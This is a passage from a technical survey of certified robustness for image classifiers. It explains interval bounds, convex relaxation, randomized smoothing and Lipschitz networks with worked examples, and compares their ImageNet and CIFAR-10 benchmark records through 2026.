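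$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad m = 2h_1 - h_2$$

The input is (1.0, 0.2), and an attacker may move each number by up to 0.08.

| Quantity | Original value | Lowest by intervals | Highest by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| $h_2$ | 1.2 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| $m = 2h_1 - h_2$ | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.88 |

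The lower limit on the margin is 2 × 0.64 − 1.36 = −0.08. Since this is below zero, the interval method cannot certify the input.

The input is still robust. Both hidden units stay positive throughout the range, so ReLU changes nothing and the margin simplifies to $2(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = x_1 - 3x_2$. Its smallest value is 0.92 − 3 × 0.28 = +0.08. The interval bound was too low because it treated the hidden units as independent. $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1 = 0.92$ and $h_2$ is highest when $x_1 = 1.08$, so the two extremes cannot occur together.

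Convex relaxation keeps track of such links. It expresses each unit's limits as linear functions of earlier units, and then minimizes the margin over everything those limits allow. In this example the hidden units are themselves linear over the whole range, so the method finds the true minimum of +0.08. It becomes approximate when a unit's input can be either negative or positive. ReLU then has a bend inside the range, and the relaxation replaces the bent line with the triangle that encloses it. If the input $z$ runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the output $h$ may lie anywhere that satisfies

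$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The triangle contains points that the network can never produce, and some of them may have a negative margin. Suppose a network has a single input $x$ between −1 and 1, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and margin $0.3 + h_2 - h_1$. The true margin is at least 0.3, because $h_2$ is never less than $h_1$. Intervals give a lower limit of 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7. With the triangles, the worst point is $x = 0$, where the relaxation allows $h_2 = 0$ together with $h_1 = 0.5$. The limit is then −0.2, which is tighter than −0.7 but still too low to prove that the margin is positive.

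Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem at the bend. If $x$ is negative, both units are zero and the margin is 0.3. If $x$ is positive, both units are linear and the margin is $0.3 + x$. The two cases together cover every input, and the margin is at least 0.3 in each, so the certificate is exact. The method can be slow because with $k$ units that could be on either side of the bend, there may be up to $2^k$ cases. Good bounds let a solver discard most of them early, but the remaining cases can still take too long to check.

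Exact verification is feasible for small networks. Gowal and colleagues gave a commercial solver ten minutes per image. On one small network, the solver ran out of time on 58 of 10,000 handwritten digits at the hardest setting they report for that network. They counted any unsettled image as vulnerable, which kept the results sound. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had shown an exact method to work on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that networks of that size had needed special training that limited what they could learn.

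Intervals take far less computation, about as much as running the network twice, so they are fast enough to use during training. Gowal and colleagues used them to compute the worst score each class could get, and trained the network to classify correctly even with those scores. They started with a radius of zero and increased it slowly. One pass through the MNIST training digits took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a method based on convex relaxation.

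Intervals can be very loose on an ordinary network, but they are fairly tight on networks trained this way. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, intervals left 8.21% of the test digits misclassified or uncertified, against 8.05% for the exact solver. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%. These results were a surprise, because earlier researchers had expected better certified networks to require tighter and more computationally demanding bounds. However, a network trained for one certification method is often hard to certify with another.

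Bound propagation needs a rule for every kind of layer. Gowal and colleagues' rules cover linear layers and increasing functions, and a network with a new kind of layer can't be certified until someone works out the mathematics for that layer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that time and memory grow with the size of the model, because the bounds have to pass through every layer. In return, the user gets a statement that is certain to hold for a particular network, input and radius.

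### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network's layers. It takes any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and builds a new one from it by majority vote. To classify an image, the new classifier $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

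The noise is Gaussian, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Suppose $f$ gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

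The proof assumes the worst $f$ that is consistent with the vote. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and $f$ labels 90% of the cloud of noisy copies of $x$ as A. An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. We don't know which parts of the cloud $f$ labels A, so we assume the arrangement that makes the A share fall the most.

In that arrangement, $f$ answers A at the points that are likely under the old cloud and unlikely under the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the ratio of these likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of $\delta$. The worst possible $f$ therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with A on the near side and B on the far side. For A to cover a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. After the move, A's share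 is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the worst case, with the numbers above, a move of 0.3 reduces A's share of the vote from 90% to about 75%, so A still wins. A move of 0.64 puts the center of the cloud on the boundary, and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also proved that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier fits the same probabilities and changes its answer just beyond $R$. Earlier proofs for the same construction gave smaller radii, so the new proof improved the guarantees for existing classifiers without retraining.

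The theorem holds for any classifier $f$, whether or not it is a neural network, so new architectures do not make the proof out of date. In practice, $f$ must classify noisy images well, so developers usually train it on them. More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. When Cohen and colleagues raised $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.00 on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

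Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on $p_A$ that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. They then set $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$, the largest value it could have, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree and $\sigma = 0.5$, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if $p_A$ were known to be exactly 0.9.

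Sampling has a much larger effect when the classifier is very stable. Suppose all $n$ copies get the same answer. The true $p_A$ may be 1, which would mean an infinite radius, but a finite sample cannot establish that. At an error rate $\alpha$, the best lower limit is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the largest possible radius is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

For $n$ = 100,000 and $\alpha$ = 0.001, the limit on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the maximum radius only to about 4.3σ, and reaching 5σ would take roughly 24 million samples. With $\sigma = 0.5$, no image can get a radius above 1.9 from 100,000 samples, however robust the classifier is.

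Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. They could classify a photograph without a certificate in 0.15 seconds, because 100 noisy copies were usually enough. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically certify only about 1% of the ImageNet validation images to save time.

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. The base classifier $f$ may still have adversarial examples well inside the certified radius, so a company that certifies $g$ but runs $f$ on single images, perhaps to save money, has no guarantee.

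Even a company that runs the vote uses only an estimate of $g$. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure therefore abstains when the vote is close, and it gives an answer that differs from $g$'s with probability at most $\alpha$. But an attacker can make the system keep abstaining by moving an image to a point just inside the radius with a nearly tied vote. The certificate doesn't rule this out, and for some systems abstaining is as harmful as a mistake.

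The certificate is also probabilistic, with a 0.001 chance that an unlucky sample produced a radius that is too large. This is not the chance that an attack succeeds, and a cleverer attacker cannot raise it. Among 10,000 such certificates, up to ten would be wrong on average.

### Lipschitz networks

A third approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

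$$\|F(x + \delta) - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

holds for every $x$ and every $\delta$. If $L = 2$, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2.

A radius follows from this and the margin. Let $\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_i$ be the changes in the scores of the predicted class and of some other class. The lead of the predicted class changes by $\Delta_y - \Delta_i$. Since $(a-b)^2 \le 2(a^2 + b^2)$ for any two numbers, that change is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the whole change in output, and so at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The predicted class therefore stays ahead as long as

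$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this formula to certify networks. With a margin of 3 and $L = 2$, for example, the radius is $3/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 1.06. If we instead bound how fast the margin itself can change, the $\sqrt{2}$ is no longer needed, and the radius is the margin divided by that bound.

The certificate holds with certainty, and it stays valid if a larger number replaces $L$, although the radius shrinks. The constant is the same for all inputs, so developers can calculate it once in advance. Each new certificate then takes one run of the network and a division. Mangal and colleagues therefore consider Lipschitz methods well suited to certifying inputs as they arrive, and think smoothing and convex relaxation require too much computation for that.

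The difficulty is to find a good value for $L$. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) showed that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. The usual substitute multiplies limits for the individual layers. A linear layer can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU never stretches anything. As the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, a network made of such layers therefore satisfies

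$$L \le \prod_{l} \|W_l\|_2$$

This product is often much too large, because it multiplies the most that each layer can stretch an input, even when no single direction is stretched that much by every layer. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 10 × 10 = 100. For three such pairs in a row, the product is a million. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, cause a similar problem. If each block has a constant of 1 without its skip connection, the simple limit with it is 2, and 50 such blocks give a limit of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

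For a network trained in the ordinary way, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their calculated limit on the rate of change was 39.9 times the true maximum, which makes the certified radius about 40 times too small. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because they used the steepest slope they could find as the true maximum. The maximum rate over the whole input space was only 1.13 times the maximum near each image, so nearly all of the overestimate came from multiplying the layers' limits together.

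One remedy is to calculate the limit more accurately. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses convex programming to consider the layers jointly, and reports limits that almost equal the true constant on networks trained for MNIST. The remedy that developers have taken furthest is to build networks for which the product is already accurate. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, each one acts as a rotation or reflection and stretches all directions equally, so consecutive layers cannot differ in which direction they stretch most.

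The Lipschitz method works well on the two-input network from the interval example. The first layer computes $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, which rotates the input and stretches it by $\sqrt{2}$ in every direction. The final step, $2h_1 - h_2$, multiplies distances by at most $\sqrt{5}$. The product of these factors, $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, equals the slope of $x_1 - 3x_2$. The original margin was 0.4, so the ℓ2 radius is $0.4/3.16 \approx 0.126$. The corners of the square of allowed inputs lie 0.113 from the center, so the whole square fits inside the circle of radius 0.126, and the method certifies the input that intervals could not.

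Orthogonal weights are not enough if the functions between the layers lose information. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) point out that ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. If no layer may stretch its input by a factor of more than 1, later layers can't make up for this loss. They proved that if such a network uses ReLU and has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so it can't represent even the absolute value function.

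Their replacement, GroupSort, sorts the values in each small group of units in ascending order, which changes the positions of the values but not their sizes. They also proved that networks with GroupSort and suitably limited weights can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

These networks are harder to train than ordinary ones. To keep the weights close to orthogonal, Anil and colleagues repeated a correction two or three times in each training step and about 15 times at the end of training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced the extra work to at most five matrix multiplications per update and trained networks with one to two billion weights.

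Lipschitz-based certification also restricts the choice of architecture, and the standard attention layers in transformers have no Lipschitz constant. Its bounds can be exact in principle, though. Mangal and colleagues cite a proof that whenever the classes are far enough apart, some function separates them with a margin that gives the exact distance to its decision boundary. The proof doesn't show that training will find that function, which may need a larger network than an equally robust function that can't be certified.

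### Why attacks can't refute a correct proof

A robustness certificate covers every input in the ball. If the proof is correct, no attack within the ball can change the prediction, however the attacker searches and whether or not the network hides its gradient. Attackers broke defensive distillation and thermometer encoding by searching better, but better search can't defeat a correct certificate because the proof doesn't depend on any search having failed.

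Attacks on certified networks are a good test of the certification software. If someone finds an adversarial example inside a certified radius, either the proof or the program that applied it contains a mistake or, with smoothing, the sample was unlucky.

A failed attack does not establish robustness. Gowal and colleagues tested a small network on a handwritten 8, running a strong gradient attack for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points at radius 0.1. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an 8. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a 2. If that search had not been possible, the digit would have counted as robust.

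Failed attacks can still be quite accurate evidence. At the same radius, one of Gowal and colleagues' certified networks misclassified 2.11% of the MNIST test digits under attack, including those it got wrong without one, and the exact solver could not rule out errors on 2.23%. The difference is only 12 of 10,000 digits. Without the proofs, nobody could have told this network apart from one whose reported robustness was too high, like most of the defenses in the re-evaluations. The network was trained to be easy to certify, so the close agreement may not carry over to other networks.

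### What the theorem leaves open

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, but the prediction may be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "panda" would receive the largest possible radius everywhere. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images whose prediction matches the known label. According to Mangal and colleagues, it is then a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius, provided that the true label does not change within that radius and images of different classes are at least twice the radius apart. Certified accuracy is measured on the test images, so it is only a statistical estimate for new ones.

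After deployment, nobody knows the correct label, and the system may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. Mangal and colleagues prove that if the attacker moved the image by no more than $\epsilon$ and the altered image has a certificate of radius $\epsilon$, the attack did not change the prediction, because the original image lies inside the certified ball. Cullen and colleagues object that adversarial examples can have certificates too, so a certificate does not show that an image is unaltered.

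Both are right, because they assume different attackers. Suppose the system requires a radius of 0.3 and an attacker moves an image by 1.0. The altered image may lie deep inside the region of a wrong class and receive a certificate of 0.3 for the wrong answer. The guarantee depends on a limit on the attacker that the mathematics cannot enforce, so someone has to judge whether real attackers will stay within it and whether they will make the kind of change the certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues note that these certificates are unlikely to cover changes such as rotating or shifting an image.

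The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. If a program assumes that each of 100 layers has a spectral norm of exactly 1, but rounding or incomplete training has left each at 1.001, the true limit is about 1.105 instead of 1, and every certified radius is roughly 10% too large. Hu and colleagues use an approximation that gradually drifts away from orthogonal weights, and they correct the drift after every pass through the training data. A certificate also holds only for the exact weights that the program analyzed, so developers who train the network further, even briefly, must certify it again.

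## Benchmark records of certified accuracy and model size

The common complaint that certified defenses work only on small networks and easy datasets fits some ways of producing certificates much better than others. Where it holds, the defenses have aged by becoming inapplicable, because the networks people use have grown enormously since 2018. The record therefore has to be read separately for each method, norm and radius.

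Certified accuracy should also be read alongside clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer has some certified accuracy at every radius, which on CIFAR-10 would be 10%. Some real networks also combine higher certified accuracy with lower clean accuracy, though less extremely. At an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, a 2022 network called AOL certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images, several points more than newer networks trained on the same data, but its clean accuracy is 71.6%, while theirs is 81% or higher.

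### Randomized smoothing on ImageNet

The main obstacle for smoothing was that classifiers do badly on noisy images. Network size mattered less, because the theorem accepts any base classifier. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million parameters (adjustable weights). They certified 37% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. At radius 2 they certified 19%, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

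Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues trained the base classifier on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. This raised certified accuracy at radius 1 to 45.0%, according to figures collected in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Two later methods that combined several networks scored 44.6% and 44.4%, so better training seemed to have reached its limit.

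The next gain came from cleaning up the noisy image before classifying it. If $D$ is a denoiser and $f$ an ordinary classifier, denoised smoothing takes the majority vote

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(D(x+\varepsilon)) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Certifying a denoiser followed by a classifier needs no new proof, because the combination is itself a classifier and the smoothing theorem already covers it. Salman and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020, but they had to train a denoiser for the purpose.

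In 2022 a team that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both better known for breaking defenses, used a diffusion model that other researchers had trained to generate pictures. Such a model learns to predict the noise $z$ in a mixture

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 (almost no noise) towards 0 (almost pure noise) as the step $t$ increases. Smoothing produces $x + \sigma z$ instead. The two match if one multiplies the smoothed copy by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and picks the step at which

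$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, and with pixel values on the same scale in both formulas, this is the step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$. The denoiser predicts the noise once, and the system subtracts it and classifies the result. The denoiser and classifier have about 850 million parameters in total, more than thirty times as many as ResNet-50, and neither was trained for certification.

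The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet under ℓ2.

| Method | Year | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing | 2019 | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 2019 | 45.0% | 28.0% |
| Ensemble of smoothed networks | 2022 | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 2022 | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| DensePure | 2022 | 67.0% | 42.2% |

At radius 2 the one-step denoiser did no better than the ensemble. DensePure, which runs the diffusion model's longer denoising process several times and takes a vote, beat both methods at each radius. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured computation times of about 3 minutes per ImageNet image for ordinary smoothing, 26 for the diffusion denoiser and 36 for DensePure.

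Work since then has mostly refined this design. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, showed what one-step denoising leaves behind. If the model predicts $\hat z$ when the noise was $z$, the cleaned image is

$$\hat x = x + \sigma\,(z - \hat z)$$

The prediction error is multiplied by $\sigma$, and in a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised images differed more from the originals as the noise increased. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore searched for the noise that most misleads the classifier after denoising, and trained the classifier on it. They report new best results for ℓ2 certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This use of adversarial training within a certified defense cannot invalidate the certificate, which depends only on the finished system's votes.

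Two 2026 papers report ImageNet figures that deserve less weight. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 45.7% at radius 1 for their method, which runs about nine times as fast as the diffusion denoiser. But they estimate a local Lipschitz constant from samples, and an estimate can be lower than the true constant, so the radius isn't strictly proven. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) report 41.1% for a network that combines smoothing with Lipschitz limits. The Lipschitz constants of stacked blocks multiply, so ten blocks with constants of up to 2 could reach 1,024, but they argue that the whole stack still has a constant of at most 2.

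Their comparison with ordinary smoothing also looks wrong. It lists ordinary smoothing at 0% certified accuracy at radius 1 for $\sigma = 0.5$, where Cohen and colleagues certified 37%. The figures listed at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 match those of Cohen and colleagues at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which suggests a copying error that makes ordinary smoothing look much worse than it was.

Small leads in this record mean little because researchers test so few images. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 images in its tests. If half of 250 images are certified, the 95% margin of error is about six points in either direction. Sampling error of that size cannot explain the rise from 37% to 54.3%, but it could explain many of the differences between rival methods.

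### Certified training on CIFAR-10

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the standard hard setting is CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the threat model used for most of the broken heuristic defenses. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained networks with interval bounds and certified about 32% of the test images, with a clean accuracy of about 49%.

Newer methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training. A typical one, MTL-IBP, minimizes

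$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}$$

The attack term may understate the worst-case loss, while the interval-bound term may greatly overstate it. A mixture of the two can be closer to the true worst-case loss than either, but it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. After training, a branch-and-bound program checks each test image to provide the proof, often taking several minutes per image. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around the input found by the attack, so the bounds grow less.

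Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods under equal conditions. Earlier researchers had often copied rivals' figures from papers that used different verification programs and time limits, and they had tuned the older methods poorly. Mao and colleagues also found mistakes in how published code handled batch normalization, a step that rescales values using averages over a group of images. With these problems fixed, interval training reached 35.28% certified accuracy at radius 8/255, and MTL-IBP reached 35.41%. MTL-IBP still had higher clean accuracy, at 54.3% against 48.5%.

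Bad evaluation did less harm with certified defenses than with heuristic ones, because a badly tuned certified network gets a lower certified accuracy but its certificates are still valid. Bad evaluation did, however, make comparisons between methods misleading.

Two papers from 2026 tried distillation, training a "student" network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained students to match the teacher's internal features. Over six runs at radius 8/255, average certified accuracy was 35.05% with a teacher and 34.89% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained students to match the teacher's output probabilities. Their method, AD-CERT, reached a certified accuracy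 of 35.84% in one comparison and 35.60% in another.

| Method | Year | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 | Clean accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 2018 | 50.0% | about 32% | about 49% |
| SortNet | 2022 | 56.9% | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Interval training, retuned | 2025 | 56.0% | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 2025 | 64.4% | 35.4% | 54.3% |
| De Palma's distillation | 2026 | 64.4% | 35.1% | 55.2% |
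| AD-CERT | 2026 | 65.1% | 35.8% | 53.7% |

Certified accuracy at radius 2/255 has risen about 15 points in eight years. The best result at 8/255 dates from 2022 and was set by SortNet, a network built so that its output cannot change faster than its input under ℓ∞. SortNet is well behind the best methods at 2/255. De Palma suspects that networks with ReLU units have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

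Neither the networks nor the datasets have grown much. Mao and colleagues and both distillation papers use CNN7, a seven-layer network with about 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Apart from batch normalization, it has essentially the same layers as the largest network Gowal and colleagues used in 2018. In June 2026 Melis and colleagues still tested AD-CERT only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs 64 pixels wide. The largest dataset De Palma used was ImageNet with its photographs shrunk to that size, on which he reached a certified accuracy of 14.1% at radius 1/255 and a clean accuracy of 28.6%. He did not test his other three distillation methods on it because of the computation required.

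### Why interval and relaxation methods stay small

Part of the explanation is that interval bounds get worse with depth. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees. Every weight is then $1/\sqrt2$ or $-1/\sqrt2$, and the interval rule makes both half-widths $\sqrt2$ times larger at each layer:

$$r_k = |W|\,r_{k-1} = \sqrt{2}\; r_{k-1}$$

After seven layers the intervals are about 11 times their original width, and after 32 layers they are 65,536 times their original width. Rotations don't stretch anything, so the true range never exceeds $\sqrt2$ times its original width. Training with intervals steers a network away from weights like these, which restricts what it can learn. The restriction tightens with depth, and some researchers have made their networks wider instead of deeper.

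Tighter bounds help when verifying a finished network, but Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that there is a limit to how tight they can get if each ReLU is replaced separately with a convex region. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. The triangle described earlier is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line, so no other region can give a tighter bound. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the triangles gave a margin of −0.2 when the true minimum was 0.3, and no method of this type can do better than −0.2 there. Salman and colleagues solved the tightest version of the problem for many MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 years of processor time, and most of the gap between attacks and certificates remained.

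Methods can get past this barrier by considering several units jointly or by using branch-and-bound, but both can become too slow on large networks.

Training with tighter relaxations also tends to produce worse networks. De Palma explains that the loosest bounds change more smoothly as the weights change, and gradient descent works better with them. Developers therefore still train with intervals, the loosest bounds available, and use more precise methods only after training.

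### Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ∞

It is natural to ask why nobody uses the much larger smoothing results to solve the ℓ∞ problem. An ℓ2 certificate does imply an ℓ∞ certificate, because for an input with $d$ values

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\;\|\delta\|_\infty$$

An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each has $d$ = 150,528, and $\sqrt d \approx 388$. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

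$$\frac{1}{388} \approx 0.00258 \approx \frac{0.66}{255}$$

This is less than one step of an 8-bit image.

Conversely, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Smoothing with 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ, so the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which would make any photograph unrecognizable.

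In 2020 Blum and colleagues proved that for any noise distribution, not only Gaussian, an ℓ∞ guarantee of radius $\epsilon$ that holds for every possible base classifier needs noise of strength roughly proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in nearly every pixel. A base classifier can add up evidence from all the pixels, so a coordinated shift too small to notice in one pixel becomes obvious across 150,528 pixels unless the noise is large enough to hide the total. At a fixed noise level, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ as images get larger.

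The result limits what a proof can certify using only how often the base classifier gives each answer. A proof that also used the classifier's internal structure could do better, but it would lose the generality that let smoothing work with a diffusion model.

### Lipschitz networks and LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks have steadily improved on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) rises from 61.4% for a 2021 network with 21 million parameters to 70.6% for a 2025 network with 68 million. For a long time, larger networks brought little benefit. On TinyImageNet, a 2023 network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of images at that radius, while another with 39 million certified 24.7%.

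Hu and colleagues attribute much of this to how developers kept the weight matrices orthogonal. Most methods stored an unrestricted matrix and converted it to an orthogonal one during training, for example by inverting a matrix or taking a matrix square root. This conversion takes more computation as the matrices grow. One method handled convolutions with complex numbers, which the standard software did not support efficiently at low precision. Another sometimes produced numbers too large for the 16-bit format that speeds up training on modern chips.

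LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices except through rounding and approximation. An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a matrix $X$, and the sum is usually no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies by a small rotation instead:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A$$

The matrix exponential of any $A$ with this property is orthogonal, and so is the product. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, so $A$ is small and a few terms are enough:

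$$\exp(A) \approx I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2$$

In two dimensions, $\exp(A)$ is a rotation by some angle $a$. Using only the first three terms of its power series gives an approximate rotation that stretches every vector by a factor of about $1 + a^4/8$. For $a = 0.03$, the stretch is one part in ten million. Over 100,000 steps it would add up to about 1%, so Hu and colleagues regularly replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

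LipNeXt also removes convolutions, which let a network combine information from neighboring pixels. The paper proves that a convolution applied to one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the picture and reverse its sign. Averaging neighboring pixels, for example, does not preserve distances, because it turns an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 into zeros. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and leaves the mixing to the orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

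The table shows results on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. "Extra data" means additional training images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 2023 | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ | 2024 | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
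| BRONet | 2025 | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt removed the obstacle to training large networks. A pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the version with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which is less than a tenth of the size. The gain in certified accuracy is modest. The largest LipNeXt beats the best BRONet by half a point with about 23 times as many parameters, though without extra data. Extra data made a bigger difference on CIFAR-10, where it helped a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reach 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%.

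At radius 1 on ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, up from 14.2% for LiResNet. Increasing model size does help steadily here. In experiments on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues doubled the network's parameters four times by widening it. Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, raising certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At that rate, it would take many more doublings to reach the 54.3% that smoothing with a diffusion denoiser achieved in 2022.

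Clean accuracy also remains low. The radius-1 version of LipNeXt correctly classifies 41.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and the smaller-radius version 57.0%, while the ordinary classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* gets 88.6% right. LipNeXt's guarantee holds with certainty and takes a single run to compute, but its clean accuracy is at least 30 points below that of the ordinary classifier.

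### Certified and empirical accuracy compared

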